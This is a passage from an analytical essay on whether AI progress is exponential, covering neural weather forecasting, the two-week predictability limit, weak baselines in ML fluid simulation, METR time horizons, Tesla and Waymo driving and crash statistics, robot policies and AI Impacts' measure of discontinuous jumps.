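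In *GraphCast* (2022), the network was significantly better than the most accurate conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a quantity, a height and a lead time. A year later DeepMind produced GenCast, which uses diffusion to generate an ensemble of forecasts. *GenCast* (2023) reports that the model, started from a single best estimate of the atmosphere, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of targets by continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and on 96% by the error of the ensemble's average. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) repeated the comparison for 2023 with the starting data available to a working forecaster, and GenCast still beat ECMWF's ensemble on more than 96% of targets.

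These percentages show how often a network wins, but not by how much. A 1% win counts the same as a 20% win, and the share can't exceed 100%. *U-Cast* (2026) gives the scores themselves for 500 hPa height. GenCast's CRPS was about 10% better than the conventional ensemble's at the shortest of three lead times, 7% better at the next and 3% at the longest.

### Daily use in Europe

In 2023, ECMWF began running neural models alongside the IFS, its physics-based model. This is a stricter test than those in the developers' papers, because all the models start from the same analysis of the atmosphere each day and forecast weather that hasn't happened yet. ECMWF also trained its own neural model, AIFS, and made it operational in February 2025, followed by an ensemble version in July.

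Haiden and colleagues estimate that the neural models lead the IFS by about a third of a day in forecasting the large-scale flow outside the northern tropics. At the old rate of one day per decade, that equals a little over three years of progress. The lead is larger for some kinds of weather. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the IFS's, with a gain of half a day to a full day for rain and snow. An ECMWF Newsletter article on the ensemble version reported improvements of up to 25%, though temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere got worse.

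Even at 15% each, it would take more than four successive cuts to halve the error, and the physics-based model was improving too. An upgrade in November 2024 improved the IFS ensemble's scores for the upper atmosphere more than any single upgrade had since 2011. By 2025 the IFS was slightly more accurate than Pangu-Weather, which had not changed.

Neural models can also go out of date, because they learn the quirks of the analyses they trained on. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the first AIFS started from the analysis of the next IFS version, its near-surface temperature errors rose by up to 20%. Retraining on recent data removed the problem almost everywhere except in the Arctic. Haiden and colleagues similarly found that the gap between neural and physics-based forecasts tends to shrink unless the networks are retrained.

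### Progress since 2023

On the 500 hPa measure, gains have been smaller since 2023. Between 2020 and 2022, networks went from far behind the best physics-based model to ahead of it. But in 2025 AIFS was only about as accurate as GraphCast, a design from 2022. ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS in May 2026. According to Clare and colleagues, its single forecast became less smooth and its tropical air circulation more realistic, but these improvements did not directly raise its scores. The large gains were in areas the first version had handled badly or left out. Stratospheric forecasts stayed accurate three days longer, and wave-height errors were about 10% smaller than the IFS's.

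Newer ensemble models show a similar slowdown on the standard targets:

| Year | Neural model | Compared with | Share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GraphCast | best conventional single forecast | better on 90% |
| 2023 | GenCast | ECMWF's ensemble | better on 97% |
| 2025 | FGN, at GenCast's size | GenCast | equal or better on 91% |
| 2026 | U-Cast | ECMWF's ensemble | better on 92.9% |
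| 2026 | Astra | ECMWF's ensemble | better on 98% |

FGN is GenCast's successor at Google DeepMind. The version in the table improved CRPS by an average of 2.7%. It is smaller than the full FGN system, so this figure isolates the benefit of the new method. U-Cast was better than ECMWF's ensemble by an average of 5.0%.

Training cost has fallen much faster than error. Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, report that Astra, their model from October 2026, roughly matched GenCast's accuracy for 9.8% of its training cost. At that rate, the cost halved about every ten months over just under three years, which is close to the estimates for ImageNet. This compares only two models, so it can't show whether the pace was steady. Astra can produce a 50-member, 15-day forecast in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Kossaifi, Kovachki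 and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, found that a large general-purpose network could beat GenCast on most variables without any of the specialised designs that earlier teams had used.

Developers disagree about how much more scaling will improve weather models. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) predicts a period of rapid growth as models scale up towards practical limits. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) found steady improvement over a thousandfold range of compute, but signs of saturation in its largest runs. It identifies the limited amount and variety of data as the most likely cause. Large networks already train on the same 40 years of global weather several times, and that record grows by only one year annually.

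One way round this is to use data that the reanalysis leaves out. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest model, which was tested over all of 2024 and then for six weeks in 2026. The model gives forecasts for every hour, on a surface grid of 0.1 degrees instead of 0.25. It also takes in recent satellite images and learns from individual weather stations. *WeatherNext 3* reports significantly better rain and snow forecasts than earlier global models, and large reductions in error at stations the model had not trained on. In November 2026 ECMWF, in *From observations to forecasts*, announced real-time forecasts from a network that works directly from observations instead of the analysis. If such models succeed, they will not inherit the analysis's biases.

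Tropical cyclone forecasting is probably the best example of continuing progress that people outside the field would notice. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) cites figures from a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center showing that, by September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other public model and, for a second season, better than the Center's official forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning. Storm strength is harder to predict. Haiden and Chevallier found that AIFS predicted cyclones' positions much better than the IFS but generally made larger errors in intensity because it made the storms too weak.

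Weather forecasting therefore doesn't meet the working definition of sustained exponential improvement. The errors that matter to users have not halved even once since neural models arrived. Training cost has fallen fast enough, but the evidence so far comes from only one pair of models.

### The two-week limit

Weather forecasts have a ceiling because small errors in the analysis grow. In the formula for $L$ above, there is no fixed limit: halving the starting error always buys another $\tau$ days. The classic argument for a limit is that smaller errors grow faster. An error in a single cloud spreads to a storm, then to a weather system and finally to the whole hemisphere, and the early steps are the quickest. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an error needs to spread to features twice as large falls by a factor of about 0.63 each time one starts from features half the size. If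 the last and slowest step takes $T$ days, the total is at most

$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T$$

If $T$ is five days, for example, even measuring every gust would allow forecasts less than two weeks ahead. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", made this kind of argument in 1969.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from a primitive model whose errors doubled every five days. The later estimates they cite are only slightly higher. In one, cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others put the limit there at about 17 days. The limit also depends on scale. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events and about a month for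 large-scale weather patterns.

Today's models are still well short of the 15-day limit, so the slowdown since 2023 is not a sign that they have reached it. Pangu-Weather's correlation for 500 hPa height stays above 60% for 9.3 days. At a gain of one day per decade, forecasts would take more than half a century to reach 15 days.

### A test of the limit with GraphCast

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to look for starting conditions that would give accurate forecasts for much longer. They left the network's weights alone and adjusted the starting weather instead:

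1. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 reanalysis and compared its forecast with what happened over the next two days.
2. They used backpropagation to calculate how each number in the starting weather had affected the error, changed the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again, up to 100 times.
3. They extended the period by three days and repeated the process, until it covered 14 days, or 32 days in a smaller set of cases.

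They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 61 cases with the longer period, the correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 60% for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had statistically significant skill at 33 days. The changes to the starting weather were about as large as typical analysis errors. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak.

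These were forecasts of past weather, and the method requires the outcome in advance, so nobody can use it to predict next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim argue that it still shows what is possible, because if errors in small features really overwhelmed the large-scale flow within two weeks, no starting conditions should have given a good forecast for a month.

The main objection is that the procedure may have compensated for GraphCast's faults as well as correcting errors in the analysis. Because it used the actual outcome, it could have added errors to the starting conditions that cancelled the network's later mistakes. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. They accept that part of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. But Pangu-Weather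 was also at a disadvantage, because it could use only one of the two adjusted moments that GraphCast starts from and doesn't take vertical air movement as an input. Vonich and Hakim also point out that the starting conditions contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather reproduced from them, so the procedure can't simply have stored that weather in the starting conditions.

GraphCast may also be a poor test of the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that neural weather models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. A network they trained could also simulate the weather backwards in time with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible in a system with friction. They attribute both results to training data that leave out small, fast features, so the network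 learns the average effect of those features on the large-scale flow without the errors they would introduce.

One test used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at the shortest time step showed rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks that saw only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time was skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may just be the accumulated error of taking 24 times as many steps. However, in the simplified atmosphere, shorter steps did not produce rapid error growth without the fast variables.

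Both Vonich and Hakim and Hassanzadeh and colleagues, whose work isn't a direct reply, agree that neural models lack the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the effect may matter less to large-scale weather than people thought, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat its absence as useful for forecasting but a flaw in representing the real atmosphere. The month-long results seem to show that better starting conditions could help more than expected. They don't show that anyone could find those conditions without already knowing the weather, which is the problem the two-week limit concerns.

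### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

In weather forecasting, neural models had to beat a conventional model that its owners keep improving and test every day. Research on simulating fluids has lacked a comparable baseline. Engineers describe moving air or water with partial differential equations, which relate changes in space to changes in time, and solve them approximately on a computer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster.

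McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network won, 4 that it lost and 2 that the results were mixed. They then checked the 76 winners against two rules:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can run much faster on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough network with a very precise simulation proves little.
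- The standard method must be an efficient one for that problem.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed and 2 were doubtful. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method won seven. Four of the ten show how far the results moved:

| Network's reported speed | Speed against a stronger method |
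|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

Researchers also seem to leave out bad results. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that experts know to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods.

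The review excluded weather and climate, so it doesn't undermine the results from ECMWF. The ten comparisons it repeated were mostly from highly cited work on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, and networks may do better where standard methods are less refined. McGreivy and Hakim also say their evidence of biased reporting isn't proof. Still, a graph of published speed-ups by year would be a nearly worthless measure of progress in this field, because it would partly reflect how weak a baseline each team chose. McGreivy and Hakim recommend shared challenges like the CASP protein contest, where researchers can't choose their own baseline.

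### Predicting stable crystals

Materials science has a shared test of this kind. Chemists looking for new materials want to know which combinations of atoms would form a stable crystal. They can estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation, but it is too slow to check millions of candidates. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network trained on DFT results to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A program uses the forces to move the atoms until they settle, then checks whether the final energy is low enough that the crystal would not break down into other known materials.

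*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and Benner, 2023) introduced a benchmark for how well models identify stable crystals. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes the task as judging about 257,000 candidate crystals. The main score is F1, which the CASP test for protein complexes also uses, applied here to the model's predictions of which crystals are stable.

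An updated ranking by Riebesell and colleagues suggests rapid progress. The top three models, EquiformerV2 with DeNS, Orb and SevenNet, date from 2024. The next two, MACE and CHGNet, are from 2023, and M3GNet, in sixth place, is from 2022. CGCNN, a well-known network from 2018, is ninth. The top six are all general-purpose interatomic potentials, so the change of approach seems to have mattered as well as the passage of time. But a ranking can't show whether the gains are growing or shrinking. Even a perfect score would mean only that a model agreed with DFT, which makes errors of its own, so chemists would still have to make the crystals to find out whether they are stable.

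## Driving cars and controlling robots

A car or a robot works through a long series of actions, and one bad action can ruin the whole task, so even rare errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If a robot needs 100 steps to clear a table and each step succeeds 99% of the time, it clears the table about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on an accuracy chart, but it lets the robot complete tasks ten times as long at a 50% success rate.

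The formula assumes that every mistake makes the whole task fail, but a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up. If the robot recovers from nine mistakes out of ten, a 1% mistake rate causes no more failed tasks than a 0.1% rate would without recovery. Failures also cluster in difficult places. A car that drives thousands of miles on quiet suburban roads may need help several times in one city centre, so the number of miles between failures means little without knowing which roads the car drove on.

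### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025 METR tested whether time horizons were growing outside its own software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and some evidence of how long the tasks take people, and it ran almost no new experiments. The benchmarks covered software, programming and maths contests, science questions, using a computer by sight, questions about videos, and Tesla's driving software.

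For all of them except driving, METR used the logistic curve from its software study and added an allowance for lucky guesses:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing. As before, $h$ is the time horizon, $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Where METR had scores for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, it estimated both $h$ and $\beta$. Many leaderboards give only a total score, which is not enough to determine both. For these, METR assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and looked for the $h$ that would produce the reported total.

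This assumption can greatly change the estimated horizon. A system that scores 80% on ten-minute tasks, with no guessing, has a horizon of 50 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.6 but only 22 minutes if $\beta$ is 1.2. On METR's own tasks, where the full data were available, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the shortcut made progress look too fast because the true $\beta$ was well above 0.6.

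Software, maths contests and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar speed, about two years behind. Tasks in the main test, OSWorld, take people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of the failures they sampled, so aiming the mouse seems to have been a bigger obstacle than planning.

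For driving, METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far the car drove itself before they took over. It weighted city and highway miles equally, converted distance to time at 30 and 60 miles per hour, and multiplied the average time between takeovers by $\ln 2$ to get the 50% horizon. That horizon doubled about every 20 months. At this pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years.

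The measure did not work for video because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models. Extending the curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro put its horizon at over 1,000 minutes, although no video lasted more than an hour. To check whether irrelevant footage was the reason, METR ran a small model on 3,000 questions whose relevant segments were marked. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant segment doubled in length, which is consistent with no effect. Answering a question usually requires only a few moments of footage, however long the video is, so errors don't compound as they do on a drive.

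METR's finding that no domain was clearly slower than exponential is weaker than it sounds, because with noisy data and a few years of scores, a mild slowdown would be hard to detect. METR also lists several reasons for caution:

- Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. People may also choose to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon.
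- Many benchmarks had no human timings. For some of the maths and programming problems, the study's author used personal solving times.
- Some leaderboards left out the best models of their day.
- Only computer use had short horizons, so there was little evidence on whether weak areas catch up or stagnate.

The study offers even less evidence about fields outside language models, because its only trend from those fields was Tesla's. METR also gathered scores on RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, but drew no conclusions from them. The evidence for exponential progress in physical tasks therefore came only from Tesla's cars, which were improving more slowly than anything else METR measured and which METR said were probably far behind Waymo's.

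### Counting how often a human takes over

A disengagement occurs when a human takes control from the driving software or the software hands control back. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. According to these reports, Google's project, which became Waymo, went from one disengagement per 1,200 miles or so in 2015 to one per 30,000 miles in 2020. The distance per disengagement doubled more than four and a half times in five years, which is faster than Tesla's later pace.

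The next year the figure dropped to about 8,000 miles, as Waymo did much more of its testing in San Francisco. Its software presumably did not become four times worse in that year. The figure rose to about 17,000 in 2022 and 2023. Companies choose where to test and have some freedom in deciding which takeovers count, so figures from two companies, or from the same company in different years, may not be comparable. The reports also cover only testing, so they leave out miles driven in commercial passenger service with nobody at the wheel.

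Tesla's Full Self-Driving software still requires customers to supervise it. Tesla publishes no disengagement figures, as Electrek has complained, so outsiders rely on a website where volunteers log their drives. When Elon Musk praised the software's "exponential improvement" in January 2025, Fortune (2025) checked that website's data. In cities, the distance between takeovers needed for safety had risen from 21 miles to only 40. On highways, the gain looked much more linear when the comparison started after Tesla had replaced its hand-written highway rules with a neural network.

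The figures have improved a great deal since. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the website's data in June 2026 and took the version with the most data from each major release:

| FSD version | Miles per critical takeover |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

The distance grew 15-fold in about four years, which is almost four doublings. Roth's fit, which gives the newest versions the most weight, has a doubling time of 0.97 years, compared with METR's 20 months. Progress was far from steady, with no gain between the second and third versions in the table and more than three of the doublings after the third.

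The numbers in this series come close to meeting the working definition of sustained exponential improvement. But the definition requires the test to stay the same, and the volunteers, roads and cars all changed. The last row is also doubtful because it includes version 14.1, which briefly scored 9,300 city miles on a small number of early drives. Without that row, the series still doubles three times.

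Roth examined why the figure had then appeared to collapse. Restricting the data to experienced testers made almost no difference, and of 17 people with usable records on both versions 13 and 14, 12 did as well or better on the newer one. The early figure was most likely a fluke. Critical takeovers have become so rare that 76% of the testers' records for version 14 contain none, and one extra event can halve a new version's score. Roth also extended the trend and found that it would reach 48,000 miles, an estimate of Waymo's level when it removed its safety drivers, in about 2031. Because the trend is based on only six data points, the 90% interval for the fleet's performance spans roughly a factor of 100 by 2032.

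Fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Roth estimates that there are about 2,700 critical takeovers for every major crash, because a human is there to intervene. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that crashes with the software engaged rose faster than miles driven in 2026. Crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186% in a year on city streets and 160% on highways. Part of the increase per mile could come from city driving, whose share grew from 36% to 42%. Another possible cause is that drivers pay less attention when they rarely have to take over. If so, better software could leave the combined crash rate of driver and software unchanged or raise it.

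Tesla also runs robotaxis with no supervisor in the car. In July 2026 it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That distance is too short to show much, because at the rate Waymo gives for human drivers in Austin, an average person would have about a 30% chance of covering it without an injury crash. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) puts the total at one million by early September. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these included supervised ones.

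### Waymo's crashes

Waymo's driverless cars provide better evidence, because the company publishes its mileage and US regulators require it to report crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 7.14 million miles. The later rows come from two updates of Waymo's safety page. All figures are totals since the service began.

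| Up to | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, same areas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.14 million | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The mileage grew 38-fold in 32 months, doubling about every six months, while the crash rate hardly changed. Running totals can hide recent progress, so the earlier totals were subtracted from the later ones for the four cities that appear in both updates. In those cities, Waymo added about 92 million miles and 54 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, or just under 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed rose slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.32 per million miles. The 2023 rate is based on only about four crashes, so a moderate improvement since then is possible, but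 there is no sign that the crash rate has halved repeatedly.

Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes did fall, from 0.02 to 0.01 per million miles between its updates for December and June, but there were too few crashes to reveal a trend. Both figures correspond to about three crashes, so the rate fell because the cars drove another 100 million miles without another known serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. This is an impressive safety record for Waymo, although the company doesn't count a case until it has obtained the police report.

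An independent study supports the comparison with people. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, removed duplicates and trivial bumps from the crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's. Other companies can't be compared this way because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes them by comparing only the types of crash, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often their cars crash.

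Waymo's crash rate may be flat because its cars have stopped improving, or because its software can't do much to prevent the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* found that in most of the crashes a human driver had broken the rules while the Waymo followed them. Similarly, *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of early test cars, blamed the automated car for only one of 12 accidents. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These rear-end crashes, which even a perfect driver couldn't always avoid, now make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

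Understanding AI's counts do suggest some progress. Waymo's cars had roughly 60 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment in their first 50 million miles, and 78 from August 2025 to March 2026, when they probably drove over 100 million miles. The crash rate per mile would then have fallen by about a third, which is less than one halving. The rate of crashes that a better driver could have avoided may have fallen faster, but Waymo's published rates can't show this because the company combines all its software versions and doesn't assign fault.

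The amount of driving that Waymo trusts its cars to do alone has clearly grown exponentially, though this growth has also slowed. In the four cities, total mileage rose by just over half in the first six months of 2026, a doubling time of nine to ten months. In October 2026 Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

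### Robots that follow instructions

Robotics has no measure of progress equivalent to Waymo's mileage. Most laboratories test their robots on their own tasks and in their own rooms, and a slightly different table or camera angle can change the result. The most useful comparisons come from running several generations of software on the same robot.

A general policy is a single network that takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements for many tasks. Google's RT-1, from 2022, learned from 130,000 demonstrations that operators recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. It carried out 97% of the instructions it was trained on. Its successor, RT-2, followed about seven months later. It started from a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, which was then trained on the same robot demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded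 62% of the time and RT-1 32%, so the web training nearly halved the failure rate.

"OpenVLA" (2024) compared an open-source policy of the same name with three earlier ones on two kinds of robot, with 170 attempts per policy on the first robot and 60 on the second.

| Policy | Year | WidowX robot | Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 2023 | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| RT-2-X | 2023 | 50.6% | 78.3% |
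| Octo | 2024 | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| OpenVLA | 2024 | 70.6% | 85.0% |

From RT-1-X to OpenVLA, the failure rate halved about one and a half times on the WidowX robot and twice on Google's. This can't be read as a yearly rate, because RT-1-X and RT-2-X came out together and the large gap between them comes mainly from RT-2-X's much bigger network and its web training. Octo was newer than both but did no better than RT-1-X overall. The tasks were also short, such as putting one object into another. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time would complete five such tasks in a row only 44% of the time.

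Later policies attempted much longer jobs. Physical Intelligence, an American company, showed its π0 policy folding laundry in 2024, and in 2025 its successor π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. These abilities are new, so there are no earlier scores to compare them with. The company's π*0.6, from November 2025, gives a clearer measure of reliability. It learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour.

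Results tend to be worse when outsiders choose the tasks. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a public version of π0 more than 300 times in 2025 without adapting it to their laboratory, and on average it got about 42% of the way through a task. That year's BEHAVIOR challenge had 50 simulated household tasks, many of them several minutes long, and the winning entry scored 26% even with partial credit. Low scores would be expected on long tasks because errors compound. They leave much room to measure progress if the organisers keep the tasks the same.

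RoboArena, a shared project, addresses the problem of hand-picked tests. Evaluators at seven institutions set up whatever scene and task they liked, then ran two policies without knowing which was which. The first round covered seven policies in over 600 comparisons. Like votes on generated pictures, these comparisons show which policy is best but not how fast policies are improving.

### How robots improve with more data

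Language models learned from the web, but people have to record the data that robots learn from. Whether progress can continue therefore depends largely on how much each new recording improves performance.

A 2024 study led from Tsinghua University used over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 test runs to measure how well robots perform in new rooms with new objects. Performance followed a power law in the number of rooms and objects the robots had trained on, while more demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. By gathering data in many places, four people could collect enough in one afternoon for about 90% success on two tasks in rooms the robot had never seen. Eliminating the remaining failures is harder, because under a power law each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the variety of data by the same factor.

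Pretraining reduces the data needed for each new task. The Toyota Research Institute compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations with policies that learned each task from scratch, using blind tests on real robots and many more runs in simulation. The pretrained policies needed only a third to a fifth as much data to do equally well on a new task. That is about two halvings of the data requirement, but a single comparison doesn't show how fast the requirement falls each year.

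Robot training data has grown quickly. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot experience in 2024. A year later another company, Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also found that its network's errors in predicting movements fell as a power law as the data grew. This suggests that more data was still helping, though predicting a demonstrator's next movement more accurately doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the job. But at a constant 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would take about six months to double its data, a year to double it again and two years to double it a third time. For the error to keep halving at a steady pace, the company would have to collect data ever faster or have robots that gather useful experience while they work.

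## How large and how frequent step changes are

A field can grow exponentially through hundreds of small gains or through a few step changes, each worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. This matters for forecasting because a field that depends on step changes stops growing if the next one does not happen.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for lessons about AI in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years early it came. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the latest improvement by the earlier yearly rate and subtracts the years that passed:

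$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are the last two records, $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are their dates, and $r$ is the average yearly gain before them. For an exponential trend, $x$ is the logarithm of the record. Suppose a record rose by 2 units a year until it reached 600, and the next record, five years later, was 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time between records, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of catching up doesn't count as a jump.

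AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend rather than from a line through a few scattered points.

The estimated size of a jump depends heavily on the trend one assumes. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at 3 years of progress at the earlier rate if the error rate was falling by equal amounts each year, 4 years if it was falling by equal factors, and 6 years if its reciprocal was rising steadily. These figures use an error of 16.4%. The winning entry's 15.3% would give about 3, 5 and 7 years. The earlier rate is also calculated from only two contests. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, the estimate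 that assumes equal amounts would have been about 1.5 years instead of 3.

An older example is even more sensitive to the choice of trend. The Great Eastern was a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

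The method doesn't work when the earlier rate of progress is close to zero, as it was for the hardest proteins before AlphaFold, because almost any improvement equals centuries of progress at that rate.

### How rare large jumps were in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, applies the method to 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. They include nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph.

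In the trends AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps made up an average of 1.4% of a trend's new data points and 14% of its total progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true shares for technology in general are probably lower. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

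Substantial jumps occurred in 13 of 16 trends in a product's features, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six trends in how well a product did its main job. Neither of those two had a jump of 100 years. The samples are small, but they suggest that a jump in one feature need not make a product much more useful. The huge steamship Great Eastern, for example, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

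Progress after a jump also varied. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The Egyptian pyramids were a similar jump in height, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. A jump is therefore consistent with both the view that deep learning is growing faster and the view that it gets one burst followed by a plateau.

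### The shapes of benchmark records

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of AI records. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in vision and language, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Nearly half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. To group the progress curves by shape, Ott and colleagues kept only those with at least five entries over at least a year, scaled them to the same height and length, and sorted them with a neural network.

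| Shape of the record curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

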